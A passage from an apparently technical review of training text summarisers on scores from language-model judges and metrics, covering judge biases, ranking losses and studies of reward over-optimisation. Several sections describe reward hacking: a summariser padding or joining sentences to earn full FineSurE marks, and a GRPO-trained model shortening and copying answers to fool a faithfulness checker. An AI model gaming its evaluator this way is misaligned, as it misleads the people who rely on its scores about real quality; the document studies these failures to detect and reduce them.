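Liu and colleagues then measured how well each scorer matched the experts' majority verdicts in comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the two GPT-4-trained models. Chance agreement would score roughly zero. G-Eval prompts a language model for a rating from 1 to 5.

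| Rater | Salience | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 0.241 | 0.166 |
| GPTRank with GPT-4 | 0.191 | 0.105 |
| Single crowd worker | 0.189 | 0.062 |
| GPTRank with GPT-3.5 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | −0.082 | −0.019 |
| GPTScore | −0.115 | −0.029 |

GPT-4 with GPTRank did about as well as a single crowd worker, and the other automatic scorers did no better than guessing. Each figure is based on only 100 comparisons, so small differences in the table mean little.

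The experts are also an unreliable standard. Agreement among them was 0.044 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and any two gave the same verdict only 55% of the time. Their written explanations show that they valued different qualities. On one article, an expert liked a summary for being concise, while another preferred the longer one because it named the poll behind the figures. No scorer could closely match verdicts this inconsistent. The totals are more reliable than the individual verdicts, because random disagreements tend to cancel out over 50 articles and wouldn't produce a result as lopsided as 33 to 11.

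The judges were also inconsistent. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, GPT-4 changed its preference in 51% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 45%. Random choices would also change about half the time, but GPT-4's reversals were far from random. It chose the second summary 74% of the time, which implies that about 96% of its reversals favoured whichever summary came second. A consistent bias like this is easier to deal with than random noise. Judging each pair in both orders and keeping only the verdicts that agree removes most of the bias, but it doubles the cost and discards about half the pairs.

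### SCURank: counting shared facts

Wang and colleagues developed SCURank, the ranking by shared facts that did better than ROUGE with BRIO's loss, because they considered rankings by language models too unstable to train on. It still uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, but only to split each candidate summary into short statements of one fact each, known as summary content units. The rest is arithmetic:

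1. A small network turns every statement into an embedding, and a clustering program groups statements that mean the same thing.
2. Each statement scores the number of statements in its group, so a fact that appears in many candidates counts for more.
3. A summary's score is the sum of its statements' scores, divided by the square root of its length in tokens.

Suppose a 64-token summary has three statements, from groups of 8, 5 and 1. Its score is 14/√64, or 1.75. A 100-token summary with a fourth statement, from a group of 4, scores 18/√100, or 1.80, so the extra statement slightly more than offsets the extra length. Wang and colleagues chose the square root because the plain sum favoured long summaries and dividing by the full length favoured short ones.

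They tested stability by ranking nine candidates for each of 1,000 articles five times. The middle column shows how often two runs put a given pair of candidates in the same order, as estimated from Kendall's τ. The last column is Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Same order for a pair | Agreement (α) |
|---|---|---|
| GPTRank, candidates listed in a fixed order | 88% | 0.964 |
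| GPTRank, candidates shuffled | 58% | 0.030 |
| SCURank | 83% | 0.846 |

GPTRank appears to be the most reliable method when the candidates stay in the same order, but the agreement between its repeated rankings almost vanishes when the list is shuffled. Much of its consistency must therefore have come from the order of the list. Using a fixed order in training would introduce a systematic error. If the nine models that wrote the candidates always appeared in the same positions, the summariser would learn to imitate the models in the favoured positions.

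However, a stable ranking can still be inaccurate, as it would be if summaries were ranked by their number of commas. SCURank doesn't use the article, so a mistake that several candidates share is scored as an important fact, and a vital detail that only one candidate includes adds very little. A summary can also raise its score by stating a fact twice, since both statements score and each makes the group larger.

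SCURank did better than GPTRank as a training signal, but it didn't always do better than training without ranking. These are ROUGE-1 scores against summaries by freelance writers, with standard deviations across runs.

| Training | CNN/DailyMail, nine models' candidates | CNN/DailyMail, one model's candidates | XSum, nine models' candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.8 ± 0.8 | 42.3 ± 0.1 | 45.3 ± 0.1 |
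| GPTRank | 43.8 ± 1.1 | 43.0 ± 0.4 | 44.2 ± 1.7 |
| SCURank | 44.8 ± 0.3 | 44.3 ± 0.9 | 45.4 ± 0.3 |

GPTRank beat imitation only when one model had written all the candidates. Candidates from nine strong language models may be too close in quality for GPT-4o mini to rank well. GPTRank's results also varied more from run to run when the candidates came from nine models, as they would if much of each ranking was noise.

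Wang and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare the GPTRank and SCURank models on 30 articles from each dataset. The SCURank model got higher average ratings for faithfulness, conciseness and, most clearly, completeness. On XSum, it won 40% of the comparisons and lost 20%, or only 12 articles against 6. Three newer language models also chose its summaries more often, but they were told to choose the summary that had more information and focused on the most important points. Those criteria are close to what SCURank rewards, so the human ratings are better evidence.

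### Are newer judges less biased?

The best recent judges are much less sensitive to order than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured one position by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 8 points for GPT-5.4 and 19 for the small Qwen3 8B. Swapping the order changed a median of 9% of verdicts on one benchmark and 17% on a harder one. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 13% and 38%.

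Qwen3 8B, the judge with the strongest position bias, was also among the most repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. A judge can therefore be consistent because it favours certain positions, which can also explain GPTRank's high agreement on unshuffled lists. Candidates from a single summariser are probably harder to judge than chatbot answers because they are more alike.

The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a more direct test with 50 pairs in which one answer was a longer version of the other and a fair judge should have declared a tie. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer more often than the shorter by 44 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answer by 12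 points. Soumik's test is closer to training, where a summariser can learn to pad its summaries if padding raises their scores. Whether summaries became longer or shorter would then depend on which judge supplied the rankings.

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, by 40 to 76 points. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. A summariser trained on such judges' rankings could easily learn to use bullet points if some of its candidates contain them.

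Researchers still disagree about self-preference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer medical questions and then rank all eight answers, much as in GPTRank. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked it, even though the answers were anonymous. Because the judges were ranking the same answer, its quality can't explain the difference.

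Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a different control. In cases where a judge's own answer was the worse of two, they replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model. The judges often voted for that answer too. This accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments, including some on news summaries, and suggests that most of it came from difficulty in telling good answers from bad.

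Both findings can be true. A judge may rank its own answer highly because it makes the same mistakes when judging as when writing, rather than because the answer is its own. The distinction hardly matters for training, because a summariser that imitates GPT-4 and then learns from GPT-4's rankings will have some of its errors approved either way. A judge from another family of models is more likely to catch them.

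Judges don't always prefer machine-written text to human writing. The small judges in *Blind to the Human Touch* rarely chose the human summary, but some of those summaries were CNN/DailyMail references, which people don't rate highly either. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues used better human summaries and larger judges. Their five judges preferred the human summary to each model's in 70% to 95% of comparisons, and crowd workers did so in 66% to 90%. The human summaries' advantage was in informativeness and faithfulness. The judges rated several models as highly as the human writers, or slightly higher, on coherence and conciseness, so training a summariser on those two scores alone would give it little signal to become more informative or faithful.

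## Ranking for completeness and conciseness: a 2026 system

FineSurE scores completeness and conciseness separately, so a trainer can choose how to weight each. Liu, Ding and Henao used these scores to train summarisers that respond to prompts for a more complete summary, a more concise one or a balance of the two. They kept the margin ranking loss from BRIO, dropped its imitation loss, and added two terms that depend on what the model itself writes.

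The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 12,000 examples from three parts of FeedSum: how-to articles, news and everyday conversations. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and made three passes over the data on a single graphics card.

### Fifteen candidates and three losses

For each document, the current model samples one summary. This joins 14 summaries drawn from FeedSum to make 15 candidates, and it stays in the pool for later passes. (FeedSum has at most 13 summaries of any document, so some early lists may have been shorter.)

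The candidates' order depends on the prompt. With C for completeness and K for conciseness, the ranking score is

- completeness prompt: C + K + δ(C − K)
- conciseness prompt: C + K + δ(K − C)
- balanced prompt: C + K − δ|C − K|

δ is apparently set to 0.1, so the score under the completeness prompt is 1.1C + 0.9K. A summary with C = 0.9 and K = 0.1 then scores 1.08, and one with the two values swapped scores 0.92. The weighting therefore mainly affects the ranking of summaries whose C + K totals are close.

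If s is a candidate's average log-probability per token and candidate 1 is the best, the ranking loss is

L_rank = Σ max(0, sⱼ − sₖ + 0.5 · (j − k)), for all k < j

The maximum-scoring loss compares the model's own summary Y with the best candidate, using S = C + K:

L_max = max(0, S(Y_best) − S(Y)) · exp(s(Y))

The control loss has the same form but uses the ratio C/K. It compares Y's ratio with the highest ratio among the candidates for the completeness prompt, the lowest for the conciseness prompt, and the one closest to 1 for the balanced prompt. The total loss adds all three terms with equal weight.

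The ratio C/K is an odd target because padding can raise it. If a summary covers three of four key facts in three relevant sentences, C/K is 0.75. Adding three irrelevant sentences halves conciseness and doubles the ratio to 1.5 without adding any key facts. The other two losses work against this because padding also lowers C + K.

### A policy gradient that only pushes down

Liu, Ding and Henao describe the maximum-scoring loss as a way to improve the model's top summary. The scores are constants during an update, so when Y falls short of the best candidate by D, the gradient is

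∇L_max = D · exp(s(Y)) · ∇s(Y)

Training moves against this gradient, which makes Y less probable. If Y is the best candidate, D is zero and there is no update, so the loss never directly makes any summary more probable.

This is close to REINFORCE with the best candidate's score as the baseline. The earlier toy model writes A (score 0.2) with probability 0.6 and B (score 0.8) with probability 0.4. With a baseline of 0.8, drawing A gives a gradient estimate of (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.4 = −0.24, and drawing B gives zero. The average is −0.144, which is the exact gradient. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.12, compared with 0.06 when the baseline is the average score and 0.27 with no baseline.

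So a method that only lowers probabilities can still raise the expected score, because the probability taken from A goes to B. A real summariser can produce many other summaries, and some of the probability may go to ones worse than A. Sampling already gives likely summaries more influence because they come up more often, and the factor exp(s) gives them still more weight.

The system therefore combines a ranking loss with something very like a policy gradient, although the paper contrasts it with reinforcement learning. It also loses SLiC-HF's main computational advantage, because it must generate and score new summaries throughout training. At one summary per example in each pass, that is 36,000 summaries.

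Liu, Ding and Henao avoid running a reference model, which they say makes their method less resource-intensive than PPO or GRPO. With LoRA the memory saving is small, because switching off the added matrices restores the starting model, which can serve as the reference. They also call DPO resource-intensive because it needs two models, but their ranking loss needs gradients through 15 summaries at a time, compared with two for DPO.

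### A margin of 7 per token

With a margin of 0.5 per rank, the first of 15 candidates has to lead the last by 7 nats per token, a nat being one unit of natural log-probability. For 60-token summaries, the total lead is 420 nats, which makes the first candidate about 10¹⁸² times as probable as the last. The corresponding lead was about 54 nats in BRIO's news experiment and 1 nat in SLiC-HF.

It's hard to see how a usable summariser could meet this target. If the best candidate's log-probability averages −0.5 per token, the worst candidate's must average −7.5, a typical token probability of about 0.06%. Yet the worst candidate is usually fluent English about the same document. The model would have to assign very low probability to nearly every word, including words that grammar makes almost certain.

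If the candidates' values of s all lie within 0.5 of one another, every pair violates its margin. The max then has no effect, and the loss becomes a constant minus a weighted sum:

L_rank = constant − Σ (16 − 2k) · sₖ

The weights run from 14 for the best candidate, through 0 for the eighth, to −14 for the worst. These are exactly seven times the advantages that GOPO would give 15 ranked candidates. So with a margin this wide, the ranking loss becomes a policy gradient with rank-based advantages, applied mostly to other models' summaries and without clipping or a KL penalty. Some pairs will meet their margins, but probably not many.

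The push hardly ever stops, so the learning rate, the number of steps and the small size of the LoRA matrices limit the change.

Ties make the margin harder to justify. FineSurE's scores are simple fractions, so several candidates may well get full marks on both criteria. The formula doesn't define an order for tied candidates, but if the code ranks them anyway, the loss requires adjacent ones to differ by 0.5 per token. The score-based margin that Lee and colleagues tested would require no gap between them.

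Liu and Henao (2025), in *Learning to Substitute Words with Model-based Score Ranking*, used the same margin of 0.5 per rank for a much easier task. Their model ranked five replacements for a single word, so the first had to be only about 7.4 times as probable as the last. The 2026 paper reports choosing the margin by cross-validation but gives no results for other values.

### How much the ranking improved

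The table shows the rank correlation between each model's probabilities and the FineSurE scores on held-out FeedSum data. The last column gives the range for the middle half of the cases.

| Model | Median before | Median after | Middle half after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.00 | 0.15 | −0.19 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | −0.02 | 0.22 | −0.02 to 0.46 |
| Mistral | −0.03 | 0.09 | −0.19 to 0.38 |

All three improved, but the order is still poor. The median Kendall's τ is 0.11 for Llama and 0.18 for Qwen, so they order roughly 56% and 59% of pairs correctly. The correlation is still negative in more than a quarter of cases. BRIO's gain on its own candidates was about the same size, from 0.05 to 0.18, with a far smaller margin.

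Liu, Ding and Henao also trained Llama with each combination of losses. Completeness and conciseness in this table are FineSurE scores with the balanced prompt.

| Losses | Rank correlation | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Ranking | 0.07 | – | – |
| Maximum-scoring | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Control | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Maximum-scoring + control | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
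| Ranking + control | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Ranking + maximum-scoring | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| All three | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Some of the correlations may be wrong. The two rows with 0.04 have the same median and quartiles as SummLlama3, a different model, which looks like a copying error.

The ranking loss seems to account for most of the change in scores, since the other two losses have little effect without it. But the model trained with only the ranking loss often repeated itself, so the paper leaves it out of its quality results. BRIO's ranking loss had also ruined generation, and adding the imitation loss fixed the problem.

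It isn't clear why the maximum-scoring loss would fix the repetition here. The model's own summary is one of the 15 candidates, so if it ranks last, the ranking loss can already push it down with a strength of 14, while the maximum-scoring loss adds at most 2. The code may average the ranking loss over the 105 pairs instead of summing it, which would reduce its push to 0.13 and make the two losses comparable.

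### Control, and SummLlama3's lean towards conciseness

The main comparison is with SummLlama3, which was trained on FeedSum with DPO. Each cell gives completeness, then conciseness, as scored by FineSurE with GPT-4o.

| Model | Completeness prompt | Balanced prompt | Conciseness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 0.73, 0.52 | 0.70, 0.69 | 0.57, 0.76 |
| Llama, after training | 0.72, 0.64 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.52, 0.92 |
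| SummLlama3 | 0.63, 0.73 | 0.68, 0.97 | 0.46, 0.99 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.88, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.81 | 0.69, 0.82 |

With the balanced prompt, the trained Llama and SummLlama3 tie at 0.76 on the harmonic mean of completeness and conciseness. Llama leads by 0.01 and 0.03 with the other two prompts. Most of Llama's gain from training is in conciseness, and its summaries became no more complete with the completeness prompt.

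SummLlama3 is clearly biased towards conciseness, scoring higher for it than for completeness even when the prompt puts completeness first. Liu, Ding and Henao take this as a lack of control, but a model can respond well to prompts and still lean in one direction. The next table shows the bias and the response to prompts separately. It gives the average of log(C/K), which is positive when a summary is more complete than concise. The last column is the difference between the two extreme prompts.

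| Model | Completeness | Balanced | Conciseness | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 0.38 | 0.03 | −0.31 | 0.69 |
| Llama, after | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.62 | 0.77 |
| Qwen, before | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Qwen, after | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.39 | 0.44 |
| Mistral, before | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Mistral, after | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.30 | 0.32 |
| SummLlama3 | −0.11 | −0.44 | −0.86 | 0.75 |

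The prompts shift SummLlama3 about as much as they shift the trained Llama, but SummLlama3 starts much further towards conciseness. Training barely widened the range for any of the three new models, and it also moved all of them towards conciseness. The averages for the two extreme prompts exclude summaries with full marks on both criteria. The trained Llama has more of these summaries than the untrained one, so including them would shrink the trained model's range more.

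The control loss itself added little. Without it, Llama's range was 0.72 instead of 0.77, a difference that could be chance.

In a separate experiment with completeness and faithfulness, training did teach the model to favour whichever quality the prompt put first. The untrained Llama scored almost the same with either prompt. After training, the completeness prompt gave scores of 0.77 for completeness and 0.73 for faithfulness, while the faithfulness prompt gave 0.72 for completeness and 0.86 for faithfulness. The method may be most useful for distinctions that the starting model doesn't already make when asked.

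### Do completeness and conciseness conflict?

Liu, Ding and Henao attribute the trade-off between completeness and conciseness to a limited word budget, but FineSurE scores both by counting key facts and sentences, not words. Adding a sentence with a missing key fact raises completeness, and also raises conciseness unless conciseness is already 100%. A summary with every key fact and nothing else scores 100% on both.

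Completeness and conciseness conflict because it is unclear which facts are key, so including a doubtful one is risky. Recall and precision conflict in the same way in a search engine.

The paper's statistical test for a trade-off is unconvincing because the way it selects summaries itself creates a negative correlation. The test excludes summaries that score full marks or zero on both criteria, keeps those with at least one score above a threshold, and measures the correlation between the two scores. For FineSurE, the correlation is −0.04 at a threshold of 0.5 and −0.85 at 0.9. If the scores were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same rule would give −0.33 at 0.5 and −0.67 at 0.9. The paper also finds a downward slope along the set of summaries that no other summary beats on both scores, but such a set slopes downward by definition.

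Song and colleagues provide better evidence. When they trained their model on conciseness alone, its summaries became less complete. Current summarisers do trade completeness against conciseness, even though the formulas don't require it.

### Full marks for one long sentence

Under FineSurE, a single sentence that contains every key fact scores 100% for both completeness and conciseness. Length and irrelevant detail don't lower either score, because FineSurE counts the whole sentence as a match.

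A summariser could exploit this gradually by joining sentences. In the earlier three-sentence example, joining the irrelevant sentence to a relevant one with "and" raises conciseness from 67% to 100% without removing a word.

Scoring faithfulness partly discourages this, because one false clause makes the whole sentence count as an error. SummLlama3's training scores included faithfulness, but the main experiment by Liu, Ding and Henao left it out.

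Comparing FineSurE with human scores wouldn't reveal the problem, because Song and colleagues calculated the human conciseness scores with the same formula, using people's decisions about which sentences match which facts. A long sentence full of padding would get full marks in the human scores too.

The paper doesn't report the number of words or sentences in its summaries, so the evidence is indirect. Its opening example shows three summaries of the paper's own abstract. The completeness version has four sentences averaging 23 words, the balanced version has two averaging 30, and the conciseness version has one of 37. We would expect this pattern if the model joined clauses to score better, but this is only one example, and it includes no summary from the untrained model for comparison.

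The share of summaries with full marks on both criteria also rose. For Llama, it went from 8% to 19% with the completeness prompt and from 22% to 31% with the conciseness prompt. Better summaries would also raise this share. The model certainly hasn't learned the complete exploit, or its average completeness with the conciseness prompt would be far above 0.52.

A length penalty like the one in *SUMONE* would reduce the benefit of the exploit. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* also includes length in its reward, alongside topic coverage.

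### A second evaluator and a human study

To check for reward hacking, Liu, Ding and Henao scored the summaries again with G-Eval+, in which a language model rates each whole summary from 1 to 5. The prompt for conciseness, from *UniSumEval* (2024), asks if the summary avoids redundant information and unnecessary elaboration. Joining sentences shouldn't help much here. These are the results with the balanced prompt:

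| Model | FineSurE conciseness | G-Eval+ conciseness | G-Eval+ completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 0.69 | 3.94 | 3.06 |
| Llama, after training | 0.85 | 3.89 | 3.19 |
| SummLlama3 | 0.97 | 3.82 | 2.84 |

Llama's large gain in conciseness disappears under G-Eval+, but its smaller gain in completeness remains. The two evaluators also rank the models in opposite orders for conciseness. These results fit the idea that training on FineSurE partly improves how the models split summaries into sentences.

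However, G-Eval+ may be a poor measure of conciseness. The untrained Llama scored 3.92 with the completeness prompt and 3.95 with the conciseness prompt, although its FineSurE scores for the two qualities differed by 24 points. Ratings this insensitive to the difference can't rule out a real improvement.

Mistral did worse on the second check. Its G-Eval+ completeness fell from 3.24 to 2.93 with the balanced prompt, and its conciseness barely changed. Its FineSurE faithfulness, averaged over the three prompts, also fell from 0.90 to 0.81, though its G-Eval+ faithfulness did not fall. Llama's and Qwen's faithfulness stayed about the same on both measures. The paper's claim that the method maintains high faithfulness is therefore doubtful for Mistral.

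Training hardly changed how similar the summaries were to human-written ones. With the balanced prompt, Llama scored 0.27 on ROUGE-1 and 0.30 on BERTScore both before and after training.

The human study used 60 pairs of summaries from the trained Llama. The summaries in each pair were of the same document but came from different prompts. Five annotators judged 20 pairs each, with some overlap, and chose the more complete summary in each pair. 85% of their choices matched the order of the prompts. Agreement between annotators was fairly good, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.64.

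This confirms that readers can notice the effect of the prompts on completeness. It doesn't show that training caused the effect, because the study didn't include the untrained Llama, which also responds to the prompts. The annotators didn't judge conciseness or overall quality. To reduce bias from length, the researchers used only pairs with equal numbers of sentences. But a summary that fits more facts into the same number of sentences probably has longer sentences, so length could still have influenced the choices.

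### The missing comparisons

Liu, Ding and Henao didn't train a model with PPO, GRPO or DPO on the same data and scores. SummLlama3 is the closest comparison with DPO, but it started from an older Llama model, was trained on seven domains instead of three, was also optimised for faithfulness, and wasn't trained with the three control prompts. Given these differences, a tie on the harmonic mean is weak evidence of which loss is better.

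They justify leaving out DPO partly by citing Liu and Henao, who found that it ranked replacement words poorly. In that study, the cosine similarity between the model's predictions and the scorer averaged 0.89 for DPO and 0.94 for the ranking loss alone. But DPO suggested better words, scoring 0.85 for quality against 0.80. The best DPO variant reached 0.86, the same as the ranking loss with an added term that raises the average score. These 2025 results therefore support using the ranking loss to order candidates, but they don't suggest that DPO would produce worse text.

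The training has no explicit term, such as a KL penalty or an imitation loss, to keep the models close to the starting model. LoRA and the short training run may limit drift, but the paper doesn't measure how far the models moved. It also doesn't report scores from intermediate points in training, which could show whether the G-Eval+ ratings began to fall while the FineSurE scores were still rising.

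The paper appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026 in July. No replies or follow-up studies seem to have come out by early December.

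## Over-optimisation measured: DPO, IPO and a ranking loss on the same data

Someone has to judge a model's output at many points in training to find out whether quality falls while a score still rises. OpenAI paid labellers to do this in 2020, but only for a handful of policies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made such repeated judging affordable by using a large reward model in place of people.

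### A gold reward model

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with PPO or best-of-N selection, and tracked the gold score. Gold scores cost very little, so the team could plot complete curves.

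They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. If R is the gain in gold score, these formulas fitted well:

- best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises and b sets how soon it starts to fall. Each method has its own values of a and b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results with N up to 1,000, then found that it also fit results with N up to 60,000.

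Suppose best-of-N has a = 1 and b = 0.2, with R in standard deviations of the gold score. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d = a/(2b) = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing all of that gain would take a divergence of 25, or about 200 billion samples per prompt, so best-of-N can't go far past its peak in practice.

For reinforcement learning, suppose a = 1 and b = 0.4. Setting the slope to zero gives log d = a/b − 1 = 1.5, so the gain peaks at d = 4.5, a divergence of 20, where it equals b·d = 1.8. PPO can easily go past this point. The gain falls to 0.8 at a divergence of 100 and to zero at 148.

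The peak is very sensitive to b. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 106. Larger proxies had a lower b and about the same a, so a KL budget that suits a large proxy may be far too high for a small one.

Policies trained with and without a KL penalty had the same gold score at any given divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

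They also distinguish random noise in the proxy score from the errors the proxy makes on text unlike its training data. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, and both follow a normal distribution, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is expected to be only 1 point above average on the gold score. Such noise halves the gain but never reverses it, so it can't explain why the curve turns down. They attribute the downturn mainly to the proxy's errors on unfamiliar text.

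The gold model stands in for human judges, but it and the proxies were all built on GPT-3, so they may share mistakes that people would notice. The curves could therefore understate over-optimisation.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC on Reddit summaries

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in methods that train directly on pairs. They used OpenAI's TL;DR data, with 92,000 human comparisons, and Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models for one pass over the data with DPO, IPO or SLiC, at seven values of β. A lower β allows a larger KL budget. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with the reference summaries, so each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points.

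All three losses depend on x, the preferred summary's implicit reward minus the rejected one's:

- DPO: −log σ(x)
- IPO: (x − 1)²
- SLiC: max(0, 1 − x)

This version of SLiC uses a reference model, unlike the original SLiC-HF. IPO stands for identity preference optimisation. Its designers argued that DPO doesn't really enforce the KL constraint, because DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. IPO aims for a fixed gap instead.

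With β = 0.1, x reaches 1 when training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities by 10. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes x up at different values of x. A negative number means the loss narrows the gap again.

| Gap widened by | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.12 | −2 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.02 | −6 | 0 |

With every loss, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO over-optimised less and generally ended with a lower divergence at the same β, so part of its advantage may come from moving the model less.

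With wide KL budgets, the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of the data is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of those. Training on the full dataset once is a common default, but it was often too long here.

Model size also affected over-optimisation. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference model, had low win rates and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest model was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues, however, found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence. The results probably differ because their larger policy still trained against the same proxy, whereas in DPO the policy is also the implicit reward model,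 so enlarging one enlarges the other.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to their results, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well, so the fit doesn't show that DPO over-optimises in the same way as PPO.

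For a given model size, the usual measures of training progress, the loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly, did not predict the win rate. A trainer who watches only those measures would miss the decline.

### How a method with no scorer can over-optimise

PPO over-optimises by learning to produce text that the scorer overrates. DPO, IPO and SLiC don't query a scorer during training, so their over-optimisation must have a different cause.

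Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the preference pairs constrain the model's probabilities. Suppose a model can write three summaries of a post, A, B and C, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability. One labeller prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. DPO's loss on these two labels is lowest whenever A and B stay equally probable. The probabilities of A, B and C could therefore be 0.50, 0.50 and 0, or 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. In the second case the model nearly always writes C, which no labeller has compared with another summary.

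Summarisers can write far more summaries than any dataset contains, so training can shift probability to summaries outside the data. In a small simulation, Rafailov and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. With all three losses, the network ended up placing a large share of its probability on sequences outside the data, and repeated DPO runs gave noisy results.

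PPO has some protection against this. If an update makes C more likely, the policy will soon sample it, and the scorer may give it a low score. DPO has no such check. However, DPO makes C more likely only by accident, whereas PPO reinforces C if the scorer overrates it.

These experiments show that training on pairs of human preferences can lead to over-optimisation, but they don't measure how a summariser exploits an automatic evaluator. Over-optimisation could be milder or more severe on pairs labelled by an evaluator. An evaluator that gives each summary one fixed score labels pairs consistently, unlike the two labellers, but any bias it has affects thousands of labels in the same way.

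### Higher likelihood is not better output

A natural response is to keep the preferred outputs probable. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps. They trained chat models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss based on SLiC-HF, with six settings for each loss.

Models that gave the preferred answers higher probability did not consistently write better answers, and neither did models with a wider probability gap between preferred and rejected answers. Intermediate values usually gave the best results. With DPO and IPO, very wide gaps coincided with falling quality after about 1,000 steps. Shi and colleagues call this likelihood over-optimisation. Letting the preferred answers become slightly less probable made the output more varied, which helped up to a point. Models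 that kept the probability high were better at recalling facts, so the best level may depend on the task.

This study measured quality with a closed reward model, so the results could reflect some of that model's biases. It also didn't test summarisation, where faithfulness to a source matters more than variety.

### Are ranking losses more exposed than reinforcement learning?

A ranking loss limits the damage from one absurdly high score, and it often trains on a fixed pool of candidates from an ordinary summariser. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn to text unlike the scorer's training data, and a fixed pool contains little of it. Neither the loss nor the fixed pool helps against a consistent bias in the scorer, such as overrating copied sentences.

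Many ranking losses also lack a KL term, and some systems, such as the 2026 one by Liu, Ding and Henao, keep adding new candidates. Adding new candidates brings back the optimisation pressure of reinforcement learning, because the scorer then scores text that its own earlier rankings helped to produce.

Gao and colleagues predict that dividing the total distance d among k rounds should raise the gold score by b·d·log k. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, two rounds would raise the gain at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to 3.0. But they didn't test the prediction, and it assumes a new reward model in every round, trained on fresh labels. A trainer who refreshes the candidates but keeps the same scorer has no reason to expect this improvement.

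The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), which studies long answers rather than summaries. Pham, Vu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages. The score was the share of sentences that a 7-billion-parameter checker classified as supported by the passages, much like FineSurE's faithfulness score. In the table, "copied" is the share of words that fall in runs of at least five words taken verbatim from the sources. Exact match checks the answers for expected facts.

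| Training | Checker's score | Copied | Words | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 1.7% | 41.8 |

GRPO without a penalty exploited the checker most, shortening the answers to about 14 words, most of them copied. DPO exploited it less. Compared with GRPO with a KL penalty, DPO raised the score more and lowered exact match by the same amount, but it copied more. When Pham and colleagues gave DPO only pairs whose two answers copied about equally, copying still rose to 44.9%, so a preference for supported sentences was enough to make the model copy more from the passages.

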